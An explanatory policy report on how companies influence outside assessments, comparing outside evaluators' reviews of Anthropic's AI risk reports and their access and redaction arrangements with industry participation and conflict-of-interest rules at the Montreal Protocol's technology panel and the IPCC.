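METR has handled smaller redactions in a way that helps readers more. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages left out of the public one, and it assessed Anthropic's reason for withholding each. Readers could therefore learn what an outsider thought of the decision to withhold them. This would have been harder in November, when Anthropic redacted far more and METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed.

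Another option is to let a few assessment authors read the full report under a duty of secrecy, much as up to three members of the EU's scientific panel can read a company's reply. They could then say whether they agreed with METR. Mowshowitz goes further and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### How the company's own report compared

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's estimate in November was higher, that progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR released a separate review of this part of the risk report the same day.

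Timing may explain part of the gap, because two unreleased models that METR examined finished training only after the August report came out. The two figures also measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared progress with earlier progress. Even so, an international assessment that relied on the company's report in September would have reported to governments that progress was slower than METR believes it was.

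METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's previous report on the subject, the February edition, did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. The report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear that METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A favourable outside review can therefore offer less assurance than it seems to if the reviewer did not assess whether the omissions were justified.

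### Three powers to track separately

A company may have the power to choose what it shares with outside reviewers, check the facts in their review before publication and veto publication. Assessors should record each of these powers separately, because a company that gives up its veto can still decide what information others see.

Choosing what to share is the power that companies use most. Anthropic, for example, announced that Claude led 26% of its measured AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Anthropic devised the scale itself. The company also reported that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of July, but only Anthropic knows whether that week was typical. The company deserves some credit for publishing these figures and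 admitting that the field has no standard method, and it wants competitors to publish similar figures. An assessment that cites Anthropic's figures should still state that the company chose the measure and the dates.

Checking facts is the easiest of the three powers to defend. A developer can point out that a reviewer has misread a chart or confused two models, which improves the review. Problems start when the developer's comments try to change what the review emphasizes rather than correct its facts. Reviewers could publish the comments and their replies, leaving out anything confidential, so that readers can see where the developer did this.

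A veto over publication is the most serious power a company can have over an evaluator. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, weeks after both had publicly promised evaluators independence. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carried the story, adds that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

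A week later Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. The levels are part of a programme in which evaluators work inside the company. This programme is newer than the one behind METR's November assessment. The table compares the three levels with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Changes the company can require | Can the company block publication? |
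|---|---|---|---|
| OECD questionnaire | Only the company's answers | The company writes the text | It can decline to answer |
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Any, since it must approve the text | Yes |
| Anthropic, second level | More information | Redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public | No |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | No |
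| METR's November assessment | Most of what METR asked for | Redaction of anything non-public | No |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If no review appears, outsiders won't know whether SecureBio failed to finish it or Anthropic refused to approve it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

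A right to redact gives a company more influence than fact-checking but less than a veto. Anthropic could stop METR from giving most of its reasons for announcing that progress had doubled, though not from making the announcement. This is nearly as damaging to a scientific assessment as a veto, because its writers are supposed to weigh the evidence instead of repeating a verdict. The newer programme's promise of "narrow" redactions would be a real improvement if Anthropic keeps it.

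Companies also choose their evaluators. An evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings may not be invited back, even if its contract gives it complete freedom to publish. Governments or an international body could reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluators.

### Tests that need no permission

Some outside testing avoids all these problems. In 2025 METR evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Qwen models from Alibaba, also Chinese, after their release. METR labels these evaluations "No company involvement", unlike those it carried out in partnership with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not select the evidence or approve the text, and other researchers can download the same models and try to repeat the tests. An assessment can cite such results with far fewer qualifications than it would need when citing a company's own report.

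But testers can do this only with released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once without any change in its underlying rate. The unreleased models make that reading untenable, and METR could include them only because Anthropic gave it access.

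## The ozone treaty: industry engineers as authors

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, relies on company engineers more heavily than any of the AI bodies do. Engineers from companies that make or use ozone-depleting chemicals help write the treaty's reports on how quickly the world can replace them. The reports have been reliable on most of these chemicals and, if anything, too cautious. The main problem was with methyl bromide, a fumigant whose manufacturers had no substitute to sell.

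### Why the treaty needed company engineers

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents, would destroy part of this ozone. Governments did not agree on binding cuts until 1987.

One reason for the delay was that nobody outside the industry could say with authority how far companies could cut CFC use. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, describes two failed American attempts to estimate this in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, estimated that the United States could cut its use by at most 25%, whatever the price. A committee of the National Academy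 of Sciences put the limit at 50%. Both groups surveyed and interviewed companies, and the academy's committee included a few industry experts. Their studies ended up supporting the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous, and supporters of deeper cuts didn't know enough about the technology to respond.

The organisers of the treaty's technology panel, set up in some haste in late 1988, also turned to industry, but they made company engineers the authors and gave them a narrower job. According to Parson, separate groups covered refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses, and each judged which technologies could replace CFCs in its area. Most of the experts came from companies that used the chemicals. Negotiators distrusted the CFC manufacturers after years of obstruction, so the organisers kept their staff out of the first assessment and admitted them in 1990.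 The sociologist Brian Gareau (2010) gives a slightly different account in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, in which manufacturers could not join the main panel but could sit on its committees.

Companies had good reasons to send their best people. The treaty already required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use, and American companies had given up CFC spray cans years earlier, so they had no easy cuts left. Each group brought together more expertise than even the largest company could, with protection from antitrust law. Its members also gained commercially valuable early knowledge of which technologies were likely to succeed.

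The technology panel merged with an economics panel in 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, an online guide from the treaty's UN secretariat (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), lists five technical committees, which cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. TEAP had 21 members in May 2026, and each committee is supposed to have about 20. *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026) reports that governments discussed reorganising TEAP and its committees in July 2026, with further negotiations expected in November.

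### Who writes and who controls the text

Governments adopted the current rules in 2012, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (TEAP) contains them in full. Members serve in a personal capacity. Governments nominate and appoint the members of TEAP for up to four years at a time. The two co-chairs of each committee, who also sit on TEAP, appoint its other members.

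About half the members should come from developing countries, and together the members should have expertise in the different alternatives to each chemical. The second requirement matters more for controlling industry influence, because a refrigeration committee whose engineers all worked on a single type of coolant would be biased even if they were expert and independent of one another.

TEAP and its committees do not admit observers. Anyone can send them information, and they can invite that person to speak if they think it necessary, but only members and people they designate may see drafts. A company therefore can't send a lobbyist to observe, but it can suggest that its government nominate one of its engineers.

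Committee members write by consensus and must reflect minority views in the report. TEAP reviews each committee's report and passes it to governments unaltered, except for editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs have accepted. If TEAP disagrees with a finding, it can attach its own comments. This prevents a more senior body that might want a softer conclusion from changing the specialists' findings, and it lets readers see where the two disagree. The terms give governments no power to edit a report, though governments decide what to do about it. On the UN's AI panel, by contrast, members have no visible way to dissent.

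Like other assessment bodies, TEAP doesn't recommend policy, and it doesn't judge national regulations either.

### What counts as a conflict, and what happens then

Under the 2012 rules, whether a member has a conflict of interest depends on how a "reasonable person" would see the matter, so members cannot settle it by saying they feel unbiased. An interest is also a conflict if it gives a person or organisation an unfair advantage, and the rules cover the interests of a member's partner and dependants.

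Under these rules, a pending job application counts as a conflict of interest, but the possibility of applying for a job does not. Strong opinions and past interests that can no longer affect the work do not count either.

Members must declare their interests every year, report changes within 30 days and say who pays for their participation. The Secretariat publishes the declarations on its website. Members may withhold information for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but they must declare that they are doing so, and TEAP must then exclude them from all discussions and decisions on related topics.

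If a member has a conflict, TEAP can choose how much to exclude them from:

- **Discussion and decisions.** The member takes no part in a defined area of work.
- **Decisions only.** The member can join the discussion but has no say in the outcome.
- **Some other part of the work.** TEAP can design a restriction to fit the case.

A recused member can still answer questions if TEAP or the committee asks. This is useful in a field where the person with the conflict may be the only one who knows how a machine works. The same rule would have suited the UN AI panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, because the panel's member from Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, could have answered technical questions without helping to decide the wording.

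Recusing somebody against their will is harder. The member and the co-chairs first try to agree, with advice from a small body of government representatives who chair the treaty's meetings, and sometimes with a mediator. If that fails, the co-chairs of a committee can recuse an ordinary committee member, who may appeal to TEAP. Recusing a member of TEAP itself takes three-fourths of the other members. With 21 members, that means 15 votes out of 20, so six colleagues can block it. Oddly, dismissing a member altogether takes only a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes out of 21. The high threshold for recusal protects engineers from rivals who want to exclude them. But it also makes it likely that most recusals are voluntary, and the rules don't require TEAP to publish them.

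Governments introduced these rules in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, where they called it essential to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict and noted that the IPCC had set up a conflict-of-interest committee. Taken literally, that standard would exclude many of the company engineers. In practice, the rules allow considerable visible self-interest if members declare it.

### A halon expert's declaration

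The committee on fire suppression has a good example. It assesses substitutes for halons, ozone-depleting chemicals that work very well in fire extinguishers, and Daniel Verdonik is one of its co-chairs. In the declaration he signed in February 2026, published in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Fire Suppression TOC Members*, he discloses the following:

- He is a vice president of Jensen Hughes, an American consultancy that advises governments and companies on fire protection, including halons and their alternatives.
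- He holds shares in the consultancy, which he says owns no stock in producers of ozone-depleting chemicals or their substitutes.
- He advises the US government on its halon policy.
- The US government and the Halon Alternatives Research Corporation, a non-profit industry coalition, fund his participation. His employer sometimes contributes labour and travel costs.
- Recent contributors to the coalition's funding were the Alaskan businesses of BP and ConocoPhillips, the chemical company Chemours, and two fire-protection companies, Firetrace and Amerex.

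A reasonable person might see a conflict here, but the contributors don't all want the same thing. Oil companies with halon systems presumably want supplies to last, while a company that sells substitutes gains when customers switch. Money from the whole group is therefore less worrying than money from only one of them, though all five might prefer rules that give companies plenty of time. If the committee had to compare a Chemours product with a competitor's, it would be sensible to let Verdonik discuss it but leave the decision to others.

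The declaration doesn't give the amounts or name the consultancy's clients. It also describes Chemours as a wholly owned subsidiary of DuPont, which spun it off in 2015, and doesn't reflect BP's sale of its Alaskan business in 2020. These small errors suggest that nobody checks the declarations closely, and the rules don't require anyone to. Even so, Verdonik has told the public far more about his funding than the UN has published about any member of its AI panel.

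Others on the committee have more direct interests. Yu Bohong is general manager of Shanghai Waysmos Fine Chemical, which makes fire-extinguishing agents. He owns some of its shares and has patents on making hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a common substitute for ozone-depleting chemicals. The company helps pay for his participation. He could not have joined the EU's scientific panel on AI if he had held an equivalent job at an AI developer.

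TEAP's three co-chairs were less closely tied to the manufacturers. According to the 2025 declarations in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, they were an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, an independent consultant from Colombia and a British professor of respiratory medicine.

### How good the assessments were

The panel's estimates of what was feasible were far bolder than those from 1979.

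| Year | Source | What it considered feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Rand Corporation | A cut of up to 25% in American CFC use |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | A cut of up to 50% in American CFC use |
| 1989 | The treaty's technology panel | A cut of 95–98% in use of the five controlled CFCs by 2000 |
| 1991 | TEAP | Virtually no use of controlled substances in developed countries by some point between 1993 and 1997 |

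The 1989 figure comes from UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which summarises the work of 110 experts from 22 countries. Technology had improved since 1979, so the comparison doesn't isolate the panel's effect. But the treaty then required only a 50% cut, and a group that wanted to protect its employers is unlikely to have told governments that they could cut nearly twice as much.

The experts also looked beyond the chemical industry's new products. They expected these replacements, HCFCs and HFCs, to meet up to 40% of the demand for CFCs. Other products and processes, such as cleaning electronics with water, would cover the remaining 60%. It may have helped that the manufacturers were not yet full participants, but the estimates became more ambitious after they joined. UNEP's *Synthesis of the reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) reports that world CFC use was already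 40% below its 1986 level and that companies had developed substitutes faster than the panel had predicted two years earlier.

Parson concludes that TEAP's judgements usually proved accurate or somewhat conservative, and that critics called it too timid about as often as too bold. He admires the process, but others agree about the overall result. An IPCC report, reproduced in GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, cites five evaluations that found the phase-out faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected. The treaty's own economics committee wrote three of them, so they are less independent than they look.

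The panel was most clearly too cautious about halons. In 1989 it wrote that no substitute matched halons' properties and that companies could cut use by 50–60% by 1997. It warned that a complete phase-out could mean accepting a greater risk of fire. Gareau notes that halon production nevertheless ended by 1993, ahead of CFCs. Users had stopped wasting halon on drills and tests, and they recycled existing stocks. The engineers' error had favored halon users, but the 1991 assessment largely corrected it by finding that existing stocks could meet essential needs for decades.

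These successes came roughly two decades before the 2012 conflict-of-interest rules, so the rules can't explain them. The rules may well have preserved trust in the panel since then. But the CFC phase-out succeeded without the disclosure forms and voting thresholds that an AI panel might copy.

### The dispute over methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide to sterilise soil, mainly for strawberries and tomatoes. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40% of the world total. When governments decided to control it, TEAP formed a committee much as it had for CFCs and halons, this time with manufacturers' experts from the start.

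Gareau, who draws on interviews and on Parson's 2003 book *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, describes a much less happy experience. The manufacturers had no plans to market alternatives. Together with many users, they fought to have the committee's 1994 report conclude that none existed, and attacked the report when it came out. A year later the committee was still badly split. Most members thought the world could halve production by 2001, but some thought it could stop completely and others thought it could cut only a few percent.

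The committee nevertheless moved towards a clear answer. In 1997 it reported that cuts of 75% were possible, and in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of uses. By 2003 it considered alternatives technically and economically viable for all uses in strawberry and tomato production.

Governments had agreed that industrialised countries would stop using methyl bromide in 2005, apart from "critical uses". An exempted use of CFCs had to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, but for methyl bromide a government needed only to find that going without it would cause a significant market disruption. The American government argued that its growers would lose sales to foreign competitors, and cited research partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission and carried out by economists at the University of California, Davis. It also warned in 2003 that refusing its request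 for exemptions could break up the American coalition supporting the treaty.

The other governments gave way and allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, about 40% of what the country had used in 1991. In 2007 the American exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes, while the EU's, the second largest, were 700 tonnes. The United States accounted for almost half of all exemptions in 2005 and more than 90% in 2009.

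Gareau concludes from this that the treaty worked for CFCs largely because the phase-out suited the biggest manufacturers and the most powerful governments. That seems right about the treaty, but the tonnages are weaker evidence about its expert panel. The committee reported that growers had alternatives, and governments granted the exemptions anyway. Industry failed to control the finding but won the exemptions by getting a looser legal test and paying for other research.

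But the fight inside the committee let both sides point to its divisions when they disliked its conclusions, and a finding from a united committee might have been harder to override. TEAP itself recommended a smaller committee and suggested considering whether its experts represented companies that sold alternatives.

The committee's current co-chairs have no such ties to manufacturers. One is a consultant who has helped growers adopt alternatives. The other, Ian Porter of La Trobe University, has led research on alternatives, according to his declaration to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. A strawberry grower might reasonably complain that the committee now favors alternatives. Under the rules, this would count as a difference of perspective for other members to balance, unless either co-chair has a financial interest in an alternative.

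Methyl bromide is still used to kill pests in goods about to be shipped, a use that has always been exempt. TEAP (2025) told governments that this use rose by about 2,000 tonnes (25%) in 2024, to around 10,000 tonnes, and that alternatives exist. Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, objects to assuming that the treaty's methods will work everywhere, but still calls the treaty the most successful global environmental agreement in history.

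### Why the arrangement worked for CFCs

The difference between the two cases has a lot to do with what companies could sell. Large CFC manufacturers such as DuPont and Britain's ICI had replacement chemicals in development, and Gareau reports that some of these brought up to ten times the returns of CFCs. A phase-out also hurt their smaller competitors more than it hurt them. Methyl bromide manufacturers would simply have lost a product. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the methyl bromide committee, said these manufacturers had no business interest in alternatives because they didn't make any.

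Profit doesn't fully explain industry's cooperation. DuPont and ICI stopped their research on alternatives in 1981, when regulation seemed unlikely, and companies cooperated only once the treaty had made cuts unavoidable. Parson found that when companies believed they could block further controls, they didn't take the assessment seriously, and the resulting reports were technically weak. Falkner (2005) argues that user industries' decisions about how to convert, along with the manufacturers' new chemicals, set the pace of the phase-out.

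Competition also helped keep the engineers honest. An engineer who exaggerated the merits of one coolant faced others who understood coolants just as well and favoured a different one. Manufacturers of substitutes wanted a fast transition, while the companies that would have to buy new equipment wanted a slower one. The methyl bromide committee also had plenty of expertise, but manufacturers and many growers were on the same side. Adding companies to a panel gives it no extra protection if they all share an interest.

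This check can fail even when companies compete. No manufacturer of replacement chemicals had much reason to dwell on the drawbacks of the whole category. HCFCs still damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs, and HFCs proved such a serious climate problem that governments added them to the treaty in 2016. The 1989 panel was careful to say that its estimates assumed the new chemicals would prove environmentally acceptable. It could leave that question open because others were responsible for answering it.

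In 1989 a separate panel of atmospheric scientists assessed the damage to the ozone layer, and another panel assessed the effects on health and the environment, so the engineers never had to decide whether CFCs were dangerous. A refrigeration engineer could argue that a deadline was unrealistic but had no say over the estimates of skin cancer. This division limited the industry's influence, but the treaty divided the work in the same way for methyl bromide, where that wasn't enough by itself.

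### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Some companies would profit from better AI safeguards. Security firms sell protection against the theft of models, and others sell tools that monitor AI agents or trace AI-generated content. A panel that assessed how well such tools work, and how soon developers could adopt them, could draw on competing suppliers. A developer that had already invested in a safeguard might also welcome a panel's finding that it was feasible for everyone. But if the evidence suggested that no available safeguard made a certain kind of model acceptably safe, every frontier developer would lose, and none would have a substitute to sell. Their employees would be in much the same position as the methyl bromide manufacturers.

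Frontier AI developers work on similar problems, so their engineers could check some of each other's claims. An engineer at Google DeepMind could probably spot a weak argument from OpenAI about a published monitoring method, but could not check OpenAI's claims about an unreleased model. The ozone panel's rule on secrecy might also keep developers' employees out of the discussions where they would be most useful, because developers treat so much as confidential.

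Rivalry between AI developers may also be too fierce for their engineers to share information. Parson found that engineers stopped sharing it when they expected the panel's judgements to bring large gains or losses to particular companies. There are only a few frontier developers, and a finding that one has the safest model could be worth a great deal to it. Company engineers would be more useful on a panel that compared types of safeguard than on one that compared developers.

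Unlike the ozone treaty, none of the AI bodies assesses harm separately. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel each cover what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to reduce that harm, with one group responsible for the whole text. Governments could split these tasks. Scientists without company jobs would assess the danger, and a technical committee that includes company engineers would assess which safeguards are feasible, at what cost and by when. The split would be less clean than it was for ozone, because scientists often need the developer's permission to study the most advanced AI models. Atmospheric scientists measured the ozone layer from the ground, aircraft and satellites without needing permission from DuPont.

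AI companies also face weaker legal pressure than companies that used CFCs did. The EU's AI Act gives developers some reason to help work out which safeguards are practical. But the ozone treaty set percentages and dates for cutting CFCs, so a company that used them knew it had a problem and when it had to solve it. An AI developer can more easily argue that it already does enough.

Most engineers in the early ozone groups came from companies that bought the chemicals, a less noticed feature that an AI panel could still copy. The equivalent would be engineers at hospitals, banks and software companies that build on other companies' models. They know less about how developers train those models, but they see how the models fail in daily use. Unless their employers are tied to one supplier, they have little reason to hide those failures.

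## The IPCC: oil company scientists among the authors

Oil company employees have helped write the IPCC's reports on climate change for at least two decades. The IPCC has had a conflict-of-interest policy since 2011, but it keeps its authors' declarations confidential, whereas the ozone panel publishes them. Oil interests can also influence an IPCC report through governments, because some governments own oil companies and governments must agree on every sentence of the summary.

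### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (ways to cut or remove emissions). Most disputes about industry concern the mitigation group, because it assesses technologies that companies sell.

Governments agree on an outline for each report. They and accredited observer organisations, some of which are industry associations, then nominate authors. As with the ozone panel, a company can ask its government to nominate its staff. The Bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, selects the authors. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees.

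Coordinating lead authors run each chapter and lead authors draft it. They can invite contributing authors to help with specific topics, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*. Each chapter also has two to four review editors. Under IPCC (2024) guidance, they do no drafting but make sure that the authors consider every comment properly and that the text reflects genuine controversies.

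Under the IPCC (2018) procedures, experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can review a draft without an invitation. For its 2007 report on impacts, the IPCC received more than 40,000 comments from 1,181 experts and 41 governments. The IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' replies after it finishes a report, so outsiders can see what a company's reviewer asked for and whether the authors agreed.

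Governments then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Authors attend and can object to wording that the chapters don't support. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments accept the chapters as a whole without negotiating their text, but for the synthesis report that ends each cycle, they also go through the longer text about a page at a time.

### Oil company authors in the 2005 report

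In 2005 the IPCC published a special report on carbon capture and storage, in which companies trap carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and usually bury it. *Authors and Reviewers*, an annex to the report, lists everyone's employer. Eight lead authors and one review editor worked for oil companies.

| Person | Employer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfgang Heidug | Shell | Lead author, technical summary and underground storage |
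| Michael Wilkinson | BP | Lead author, capture |
| Olav Kaarstad | Statoil | Lead author, transport |
| Tore Torp | Statoil | Lead author, underground storage |
| Rami Kamal | Saudi Aramco | Lead author, underground storage |
| Paulo Rocha | Petrobras | Lead author, underground storage |
| Biswajit Basu | Oil and Natural Gas Corporation (India) | Lead author, underground storage |
| Haroon Kheshgi | ExxonMobil | Lead author, ocean storage |
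| Arthur Lee | Chevron | Review editor, underground storage |

The chapter on underground storage had 22 lead authors, and oil companies employed almost a quarter of them. There was good reason to include some oil company scientists, because Statoil had been injecting carbon dioxide beneath the North Sea since 1996 and few people outside the industry had comparable experience. But the companies also had a lot to gain from a favourable chapter, because underground storage offers them a way to keep selling their products under emissions limits.

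The IPCC partly balanced the oil company scientists with people from environmental groups. Greenpeace employees were lead authors on the chapters about underground and ocean storage, and one of Lee's fellow review editors came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. No company employee was a coordinating lead author. Shell, Statoil, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute also had staff among the expert reviewers, so the industry commented on chapters that its people had helped write.

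It is hard to say what difference the oil company authors made. The report concluded that well-chosen and well-managed underground sites would very likely retain more than 99% of the carbon dioxide for 100 years, which favored the industry. But geologists at universities and public institutes signed the same finding, and a list of authors doesn't show who drafted which sentence.

Critics now say the IPCC has been too optimistic about the technology. Haas and Denker's *Lobby-Skandal beim Weltklimarat?* reports that pilot projects have often captured only 30–60% of the carbon dioxide. It also quotes the climate modeller Detlef van Vuuren, who says recent scenarios use the technology less than those of the early 2010s did. These criticisms are a reason to look closely at who assesses the technology, but the optimism came partly from academic models and doesn't show that oil company authors slanted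 the text.

Oil company employees continued to take part in later assessments. In the sixth, Mustafa Babiker, an economist at Saudi Aramco, was one of two coordinating lead authors for the chapter on cross-sector perspectives, and a Chevron employee was a review editor for the chapter on energy systems, Truthout reports. IPBES, the biodiversity platform, also let company scientists help write its pollinator assessment.

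### The conflict-of-interest policy of 2011

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy in 2005. It adopted one after a crisis over its 2007 assessment, which wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The Council recommended a rigorous policy on conflicts of interest.

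The Council also pointed to the US National Research Council's rules as a possible model. According to an IPCC (2011) background paper, these rules distinguished strong opinions from conflicts of interest and kept disclosure forms confidential. They also covered how far authors would be reviewing their own work or their employer's. Confidentiality therefore came from the outside reviewers, rather than from the IPCC trying to protect itself.

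The task group that drafted the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy looked at other international organisations' rules for salaried staff, but decided these were inappropriate for unpaid scientists and might deter them (IPCC, 2011). Governments adopted the policy in May 2011 and added detailed procedures, a disclosure form and a standing committee that November (IPCC, 2016). The committee consists of the IPCC's own elected leaders and two legal experts from its parent UN agencies.

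The version now in force, which the IPCC (2024) last amended in Sofia, works as follows for authors and review editors:

1. Before starting work, they declare relevant jobs, consultancies, research support, investments, patents, expert testimony and non-financial roles. They update the form every year.
2. The bureau of their working group, made up of its co-chairs and vice-chairs, decides whether they have a conflict.
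3. If they do, the bureau looks for a way to resolve it. The author might sell some shares, for example, or stay out of certain discussions or decisions.
4. If nothing resolves the conflict, the author normally can't take part. In exceptional cases the standing committee can let an author stay who makes a "unique contribution", provided that the IPCC can prevent harm to the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons.

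Like the ozone panel's rules, the fourth step allows an exception for an expert nobody else can replace. But the committee is required to publish a conflict only if the bureau couldn't resolve it, so the public doesn't learn about conflicts the bureau decides were resolved or never existed.

The policy is also ambiguous about what counts as a conflict of interest. It first defines one broadly, as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or create an unfair advantage. One paragraph later, it says that a conflict exists where a person "could secure a direct and material gain" from an IPCC report. An oil company's employee assessing the future of oil probably has a conflict under the first definition, but under the second, the bureau could reasonably answer that no single chapter will change the employee's salary.

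Contributing authors, expert reviewers and government delegates don't have to declare anything under the policy. The ozone treaty's 2012 rules repeat much of the IPCC's wording.

### The Greenpeace author

In May 2011, days before governments adopted the policy, the IPCC released a summary of its special report on renewable energy. The press release opened with the claim that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by mid-century with the right policies. The exact figure, 77%, came from the most optimistic of the 164 scenarios the report reviewed.

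Greenpeace had produced that scenario with the European Renewable Energy Council, a trade association. Sven Teske of Greenpeace International helped write it and was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that selected it as one of four to examine in detail. Steve McIntyre, a Canadian blogger who often criticises climate science, pointed this out in June. It also troubled Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who accepts mainstream climate science.

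There was a reasonable defence. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center had done the modelling, a journal had published the scenario, and Teske was one of many authors on the chapter. The other three scenarios had much lower shares of renewables, and the summary gave the full range. The IPCC had also disclosed Teske's employer. The worst decision was probably to open the press release with the highest figure, and there is no evidence that Teske made it.

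Still, if an ExxonMobil employee had helped select an ExxonMobil scenario and the IPCC had then led a press release with it, Greenpeace would have been furious. Nonprofit campaigning groups have interests too. In this case companies also had a stake, because the trade association's members sold renewable energy.

It isn't clear that the new policy would have prevented any of this. The policy doesn't treat a strongly held view as a conflict, and Teske had no obvious financial interest. The InterAcademy Council's suggestion about authors who review their own work would have covered him, but the policy doesn't include it. Banning authors from reviewing their own work would be impractical, since the leading researchers on a subject have usually written many of the papers that an assessment needs to cite. The IPCC could instead ask a colleague to draft any passage that relies heavily on an author's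 own study.

### How fossil fuel interests reach the summary through governments

A government may speak for an oil company that has no seat at an IPCC approval meeting. The Saudi state, for example, controls Saudi Aramco and sends a delegation with the same right to object as any other.

Saudi Arabia's influence on the wording goes back to the IPCC's early years. In 1995 the draft summary on climate science described human influence on the climate as "appreciable". *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, recounts how Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought the finding at the approval meeting in Madrid, where the delegates eventually settled on "discernible". This weakened the finding, because an influence can be discernible without being large.

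For later reports, it is easier to show that the summary differs from the chapters than to show who caused the difference. According to the full 2022 mitigation report, limiting warming to 2°C would mean leaving 30% of proven oil reserves, 50% of gas and 80% of coal in the ground. The summary said only that "a substantial amount" of fossil fuels would go unburned, and added that carbon capture could allow people to use them for longer. The New Republic's *Why Is the U.N.’s Climate Panel Tiptoeing Around Fossil Fuels?* attributes the difference to haggling by large polluters. That is plausible, but authors also have to drop figures when they cut nearly 3,000 pages to 63.

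Citing leaked documents, ZNetwork's *How Meat and Fossil Fuel Producers Watered Down the Latest IPCC Report* reports that Brazil and Argentina got the IPCC to remove passages about the harm done by meat, and that Saudi Arabia obtained changes that put carbon capture on a par with renewables. If so, beef producers have influenced the report in the same way as oil producers.

Governments also lobby during the review, when authors are free to refuse the changes they ask for. Unearthed (2021), Greenpeace's journalism unit, obtained tens of thousands of leaked comments on the draft mitigation report from governments, companies, academics and others. Unearthed accused fossil fuel producers, including Australia and Saudi Arabia, of trying to weaken the text. Mark Maslin of University College London told the Science Media Centre that many countries use the review to lobby scientists. Another scientist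 said the lobbying had not damaged the report's credibility because the authors had resisted it. This defence applies better to the chapters than to the summary, because authors can't insist on including a true sentence in the summary, although they can block a false one.

The approval meeting is the last of several opportunities for governments to influence a report. *Politics of approval*, a study of the IPCC, traces their influence back to the election of the Bureau, the outline and the nomination of authors. Governments can also affect when a report comes out. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on dates for the seventh assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’* (2026). Many wanted all three main reports before the end of 2028, when countries will formally take stock of their progress under the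 Paris Agreement.

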